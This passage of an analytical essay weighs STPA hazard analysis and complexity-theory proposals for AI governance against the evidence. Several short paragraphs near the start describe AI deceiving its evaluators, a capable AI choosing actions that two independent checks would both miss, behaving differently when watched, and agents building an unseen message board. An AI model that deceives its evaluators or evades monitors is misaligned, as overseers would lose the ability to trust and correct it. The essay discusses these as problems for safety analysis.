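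His conclusions are more specific than his examples. He advises against training a model with error-prone human evaluators first and better ones later, because the model could learn to fool the weak evaluators and then improve its deception as they improve. He compares this to giving bacteria low doses of an antibiotic. He also proposes using a variety of models, training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and not building some systems. A developer could test the advice about evaluators by training one model with good evaluators throughout and another with weak ones first, then comparing how often each model deceives its evaluators.

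The general argument is weaker. If "complex" partly means "hard to understand", then "complex systems are hard to control" is close to circular. The examples also mostly describe a single attempt, but people can respond when an attempt fails, as when a city introduces a toll after its new road fills up. And a network whose weights are fixed after training fits the definition of a complex adaptive system less well than the larger system that includes its users and the developer who retrains it. Steinhardt himself makes the related point that users and other software form a larger adaptive system around the model.

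Repeated attempts help only if people survive the first one and can trust what they learn from it. A serious objection to using these methods on very capable AI is that they were developed for systems whose purpose was known and whose parts could fail but didn't deceive anyone. A pressure sensor may give a false reading, but not because an inspector is watching, as a very capable AI might.

STPA can partly account for false feedback. An analyst can list "the feedback is false" as a cause without saying why, and then require a second, independent source. How much the second source helps depends on why the feedback is false. If two checks each independently miss 10% of faults, together they miss 1%. But a system that has information about how both checks work, and acts to evade them, could choose only actions that both would miss.

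The attack on Hugging Face shows another limit. A control diagram of OpenAI's test would have shown isolated agents, without the message board they built. But OpenAI had already erased an earlier board, and an analyst who asked how the people planning the next test would learn about it might have noticed the missing feedback. Rismani and colleagues did not study autonomous agents of this kind, but the case fits their modest claim that mapping where people have control also shows where they don't.

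### Does STPA find more hazards than other methods?

ICAO (2024), the UN's civil aviation agency, has published guidance on STPA, so the method has gained some acceptance. According to slides from AVIATE (2024), a supporter of the method at the University of Illinois, controlled studies show that the systems approach finds more causes of accidents, and it costs "orders of magnitude" less.

The evidence is limited. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group listed.

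| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find. But the three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the lists without removing duplicates. If so, three methods that found exactly the same requirements would each have scored 33%. The column would then show that the STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists, not that FMEA missed two-thirds of the requirements. STPA took the longest but produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. The comparison used only nine lists, all written by people with little experience of safety analysis.

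A case study with a real product gave a more even result. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the two methods on a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. When the researchers matched the two lists, 11 of STPA's hazards had no counterpart in FMEA's, and 8 of FMEA's had none in STPA's. (Their diagram gives 9 for STPA, apparently because two of its hazards each matched two in the other list.)

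Only two of the 11 extra hazards STPA found came from interactions between parts, where Leveson's theory predicts its advantage should lie. Six involved the failure of a component. STPA described causes in more detail than FMEA, especially delayed or missing signals. But FMEA ranks hazards by severity, likelihood and how easily existing checks would detect the cause. STPA has no such step, so a hospital with a long list of unsafe actions would need another way to decide which to deal with first.

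The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If matching hazards are counted once, STPA found 11 of FMEA's 19 hazards, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all hazards, its 22 imply a total of about 38. The two methods together found 30, which leaves about eight that neither found. The true number could easily be higher, because hazards that are obvious with one method tend to be obvious with the other.

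Other comparisons are weaker evidence of which method is better. Leveson and colleagues found that STPA revealed hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that a standard aviation procedure had omitted, but STPA is Leveson's own method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that an extended version, DeepSTPA, finds more hazards than ordinary STPA. However, DeepSTPA also takes longer and models the system in more detail, and the number of hazards found depends partly on how much work the analysts do.

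No study here shows that STPA generally finds more of the hazards that matter. The results do support using it alongside FMEA, since each method found hazards the other missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a better standard than comparing lists of hazards, which is to compare the causes analysts predicted with what went wrong over a system's lifetime.

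Researchers could test hazard-analysis methods for AI on past incidents. They would give several teams one method each, the same number of hours and the documents that existed before an incident, then count how many of the causes later found by investigators each team had listed. The teams must not recognise the case, so a little-known failure in one hospital would make a better test than the attack on Hugging Face.

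## What does complexity theory change in AI governance?

A hospital can repeat its hazard analysis whenever it changes a rule, but a government can take years to change a law. Its rules also have to cover thousands of AI systems, most of which its officials will never inspect. Several groups of researchers think complexity theory should change how governments write these rules. Much of their advice is sensible, but a good deal of it would apply equally to any new and poorly understood technology.

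### From cascades to policy

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, make the fullest version of the argument. They start from properties of AI and its surroundings, including fast growth, abilities that are hard to predict, feedback loops and failures that spread. From these they infer a problem of timing. By the time officials understand what a system does, it may be too late to intervene effectively. (This doesn't depend on the disputed claim that abilities appear suddenly, since gradual improvement can also be hard to forecast.) They draw three recommendations from it:

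1. Governments should be able to act early and on a large scale. If a widely used stock-trading tool has a vulnerability, regulators may need to step in before anyone loses money, and to reach everyone who uses it. People checking by hand may be too slow, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.
2. Institutions should keep revising their rules as information arrives, as some environmental agencies do. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules, because nobody can list every contingency in advance.
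3. Regulators should accept weaker evidence when a risk can spread. For example, they might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red teaming, without waiting for the final ones.

The second recommendation makes the third harder to carry out. Kolt and colleagues point out that nobody knows what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk AI systems, and they defend this vagueness because it leaves regulators room to respond. But they also criticize regulators for avoiding decisions by waiting for more evidence, and a regulator who has never said how much evidence is enough can keep waiting indefinitely.

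### When is it worth acting early?

The third recommendation rests on the claim that delay often multiplies the harm, while the costs of acting early only add up. In an example with invented numbers, a warning suggests that a fault has done 10 units of damage. Regulators will know for certain in six weeks, and extra safeguards until then cost 5 units whether or not the warning is right. If the fault spreads and total damage doubles every week, it reaches 640 units after six weeks, so waiting adds 630. If the fault doesn't spread and does another 10 units of damage each week, waiting adds only 60.

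Acting early is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 5/60 (8.3%) for the fault that doesn't spread, or 5/630 (0.8%) for the one that does. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies acting on weak evidence in both cases. Complexity theory adds a reason to act on warnings about a tenth as likely to be right when failures multiply.

If each AI failure causes well under one further failure on average, cascades stay small and a regulator loses little by waiting. Kolt and colleagues accept that the case for early action depends on how closely AI systems connect with other systems. They compare early action on AI to closing borders early in a pandemic, but epidemiologists can estimate how fast infections double. A regulator who can't estimate how fast AI failures spread doesn't know which of the two thresholds applies.

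There are good objections to acting early, even when failures might spread. A regulator who acts on every warning with a 1% chance of being right will be wrong about 99 times in 100, and companies may stop taking the warnings seriously. The harm from a mistaken rule can also compound. If a rule cuts a useful technology's yearly growth from 10% to 8%, its output is 31% lower after 20 years. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers who panic about a new AI ability may regulate it in ways that lock in some of its more dangerous features. For instance, an expensive licence could drive out small developers and leave everyone relying on the same few models.

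The best reply is to choose early measures that are easy to undo. For example, a regulator could require an extra test before release and let the requirement lapse after six months unless it is renewed, which limits the harm if the requirement was a mistake. Kolt and colleagues' example of early action, adding guardrails after interim test results, is also easy to undo. Governments sometimes renew temporary rules out of habit, however, and the reply works only if the rules actually expire when they are no longer needed. It also doesn't justify permanent early rules, such as licensing a whole industry before anyone knows which of its products are dangerous.

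### The same theory, different advice

LaForge and colleagues apply complexity theory to international institutions. They support a Global AI Observatory, an idea from Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen. The observatory would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify thresholds of unacceptable risk. LaForge and colleagues also want public computing centres for researchers and start-ups, hotlines between rival governments, and layered accountability, from disclosure to voluntary standards to binding liability. They oppose blanket protection of AI companies from lawsuits, because courts can work out sensible limits case by case.

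*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024), a working paper for the Indian Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council, proposes human overrides, partitions between AI systems, transparency, clear liability and a specialist regulator. Neither the council nor the government endorses its contents. The paper's model is financial regulation, where stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall sharply and company directors are personally accountable for some corporate failures.

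These writers share a theory but disagree about what to do. Sanyal and colleagues want several qualified people to approve each high-risk action, but Kolt and colleagues doubt that manual oversight can work at the necessary scale. Sanyal and colleagues also want one regulator with a broad mandate, whereas *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* recommends spreading decisions over many overlapping institutions. Calling AI a complex adaptive system can't settle either disagreement. Settling the first requires measuring how quickly failures spread and how quickly people can check them.

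The table compares the ordinary case for each recommendation with what complexity theory adds to it.

| Recommendation | Ordinary reason | What complexity theory adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act before harm is certain | The expected damage exceeds the cost of acting | Weaker evidence is enough if failures multiply |
| Revise rules regularly | Officials learn more over time | Companies adapt, so a rule that worked can stop working |
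| Partition AI systems | One fault does less damage | A way to work out which connections to cut, and how many |
| Require human overrides | Machines make mistakes | A reason for doubt, since a cascade may outrun people |
| Require disclosure and audits | Regulators need information | A reason to record connections as well as single systems |
| Make developers liable | Companies take more care if they pay for harm | Little |
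| Set up hotlines | A rival may mistake an accident for an attack | Little |
| Fund public computing centres | More people can afford to do research | Protection from shared faults, if the centres produce different models |

Complexity theory strengthens the case for partitions most. In the network where each failing service reached six others and caused an average of 1.2 further failures, partitions that reduced the connections from six to four would lower the average to 0.8, and cascades would die out. Cutting the connections of a few hubs may be enough. This supports partitions in some places, but Sanyal and colleagues want them everywhere, however low the risk, and even inside AI models. Partitions also don't protect against a fault in a shared model.

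Mint's *CAS Regulations for AI*, a newspaper column about the working paper, objects that universal partitions would be virtually impossible. Developers have already built much of AI from shared modules, so isolating power grids or weapons would mean building their software from scratch. That is a good argument for isolating only a few critical systems. The column also argues that so many products are connected that nobody may be able to hold one person or company responsible for an outcome. This is less convincing, because lawmakers can decide in advance who pays, or how to divide the cost, without identifying a single cause.

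The comparison with finance has limits too. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because it has a market index to base the halt on, and AI has no equivalent measure. Traders also adapt their behavior when they expect a halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after it had stopped trading on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. An AI regulator that announced a similar trigger could expect companies to adapt too.

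Sanyal and colleagues also apply their theory inconsistently. They criticise the EU for sorting AI systems by risk, arguing that risks in an unpredictable system are hard to classify. Yet their own plan for tracing liability sorts sectors and apps by risk level.

### What student dropout can teach regulators

In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Hugo Paz argues that lessons from universities transfer to AI because the two have the same structure. He studied engineering students at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. The longest chain of prerequisites had 14 courses and took at least seven semesters, so failing an early course could delay everything after it. Students who completed too few courses also lost some enrolment rights, which made them more likely to drop out than their results alone would explain.

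Paz then simulated reforms. Better teaching and looser enrolment rules each helped only modestly unless the university also shortened the chains. Some combinations of reforms kept students enrolled longer without reducing the number who dropped out.

Paz argues that regulators make similar mistakes with AI, and calls the similarity between the two systems a formal "structural isomorphism". In mathematics, an isomorphism matches every part of one system to a part of another and preserves all the relations between them. Paz matches only five general properties, including feedback and path dependence, which economies and immune systems also have. He doesn't identify what in AI corresponds to a 14-course chain, or which equation the two systems share. Regulators therefore can't infer anything about AI from the size, or even the direction, of an effect at the university.

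In his own example of regulation, if the law imposes duties on high-risk systems, a company may split a product into components so that none counts as high-risk. Students, by contrast, can't rearrange a university's prerequisites. A map of connections between AI systems may therefore go out of date because a regulator has started to use it.

This objection is less damaging to Paz's five methods than to the isomorphism. He recommends using only information available when a decision has to be made, mapping connections, treating different kinds of organisation separately, identifying causes, and simulating how people will respond to a rule. The first came from a mistake in early versions of his dropout model, which looked impressive because they used information from later in the students' courses. Removing that information made the model less accurate but more useful. Forecasters in any field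 can make this mistake, whether or not the system is complex.

Paz acknowledges that his evidence comes from one university, that nobody has implemented his framework for AI, and that he developed both frameworks himself. Before a new rule takes effect, a regulator could test the approach by publishing a simulated forecast of how companies will respond. If lawyers who know the industry predict the response equally well, the simulation adds little.

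### Laws that resemble the advice

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", but Kolt and colleagues argue that it lacks a systems view. Its definition includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety or society. They say this wording arguably treats systemic risk as large-scale harm and overlooks cascades that nobody could foresee.

Their quotation leaves out the end of the Act's definition, which requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The Act therefore does mention spread, but it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This test describes a single model without considering its connections to the rest of the system. A hundred hospitals that relied on the same small model could all fail together even if its training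 fell below that threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, partly based on how many businesses use them, which is closer to an approach based on complexity theory.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and developers who sign it agree to define levels of risk in advance and plan how they will respond when a model reaches them. This resembles Kolt and colleagues' third recommendation, but the code defines these levels mainly by what a single model can do, and AI companies' own safety policies had used similar levels since 2023.

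Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". So it doesn't have to wait for harm, though a court might not accept interim test results as substantiation.

Kolt and colleagues expected the Act itself to be difficult to amend, although the Commission can change certain provisions without a new law. Yet the EU amended it within two years. According to The National Law Review, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans, effective December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

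Adaptive governance, in Kolt and colleagues' sense, requires officials to learn from the systems they govern, so a rule can change without being adaptive. Their own list of adaptation mechanisms includes a US president's power to revoke an executive order, which President Trump used in January 2025 to cancel the previous administration's order on AI. The revocation shows flexibility, but the change of administration explains it at least as well as new information about AI does.

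It is similarly unclear whether complexity theory shaped India's guidelines of November 2025. News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports that the government's chief scientific adviser emphasised a "flexible, adaptive" approach and "sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision. Sanyal and colleagues had also recommended sandboxes in their working paper. But the law firm JSA traces the guidelines' seven principles to a committee report issued by India's central bank. The guidelines also rely on existing laws and regulators, whereas Sanyal and colleagues proposed a new regulator.

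Showing that a rule derives from complexity theory would require a drafting document that relies on the theory, or a provision that makes little sense without it. A duty that begins when a certain number of essential services depend on one model would be a good candidate for such a provision. The power to update a list is weak evidence because EU laws on many other subjects include it.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

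Kolt and colleagues leave open how regulators would set thresholds in practice. One possible method, used by ecologists and climate scientists, is to look for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

The office that delegates decisions to AI shows why recovery might slow down. Suppose colleagues gradually become less suspicious of AI, which lowers the office's tipping point from 40% to 5%. If someone then raises delegation from zero to 1%, half of the increase takes about 16 months to disappear, compared with less than two months when the tipping point was 40%.

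Slow recovery also makes fluctuations larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In a simple model, a fraction φ of each deviation x remains at the next measurement, and a random shock ε is added:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ

If σ² is the variance of the shocks, the variance V of the deviations settles where V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

| φ | Measurements until half a deviation is gone | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
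| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Researchers look for two warning signs: rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning each measurement increasingly resembles the one before. In an experiment reported in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

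The method also gives false alarms. Variance can rise because the shocks get bigger. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found in 2016 that stock prices became more variable before crashes but did not recover more slowly, which suggests the crashes weren't tipping points of this kind. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that collapsed purely by chance. When they examined only the populations that had collapsed, many showed apparent warning signs. A study that tests the method only on famous collapses will therefore make it look too reliable.

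Other transitions come without warning. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen searched Greenland ice cores for signs of slowing before abrupt warmings during the last ice age and found none. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state to the other. A new manager's order could push the office past its tipping point in the same way. The pull towards zero would not have weakened beforehand, so there would be no slowing to detect.

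Even a fairly accurate test would mostly give false alarms if tipping points are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 AI services are approaching a tipping point. A test that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise 114 alarms, of which only 16 would be correct. This result could justify a closer look at each of the 114 services, but not shutting them all down.

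Few AI data series suit the test, which needs frequent measurements of one quantity in a system that otherwise stays much the same. Benchmark scores are unsuitable because each new model is a different system. The tax office that handles one week's cases a year without AI would need decades to collect enough measurements. The share of AI suggestions that triage nurses override is more promising, since a hospital could record it every day. But to compare two 100-day periods, the hospital would have to keep its software and staffing rules unchanged for 200 days. Even then, a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.7 would be less than two standard errors.

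The hospital could measure recovery more directly by recording how long nurses take to return to their usual rate of overrides after each outage. If this time kept growing after disruptions of the same size, the hospital would have evidence of slower recovery without needing a long series.

A regulator could monitor cascades by tracking R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the average cascade grows from 2 failures to 10 and then to 100, so growing cascades could give a warning before R passes 1. A developer could track the same figure while adding agents to a population in stages. Both would need incident reports that record which failure led to which, because a count of failures alone can't distinguish a cascade from a fault that many services share.
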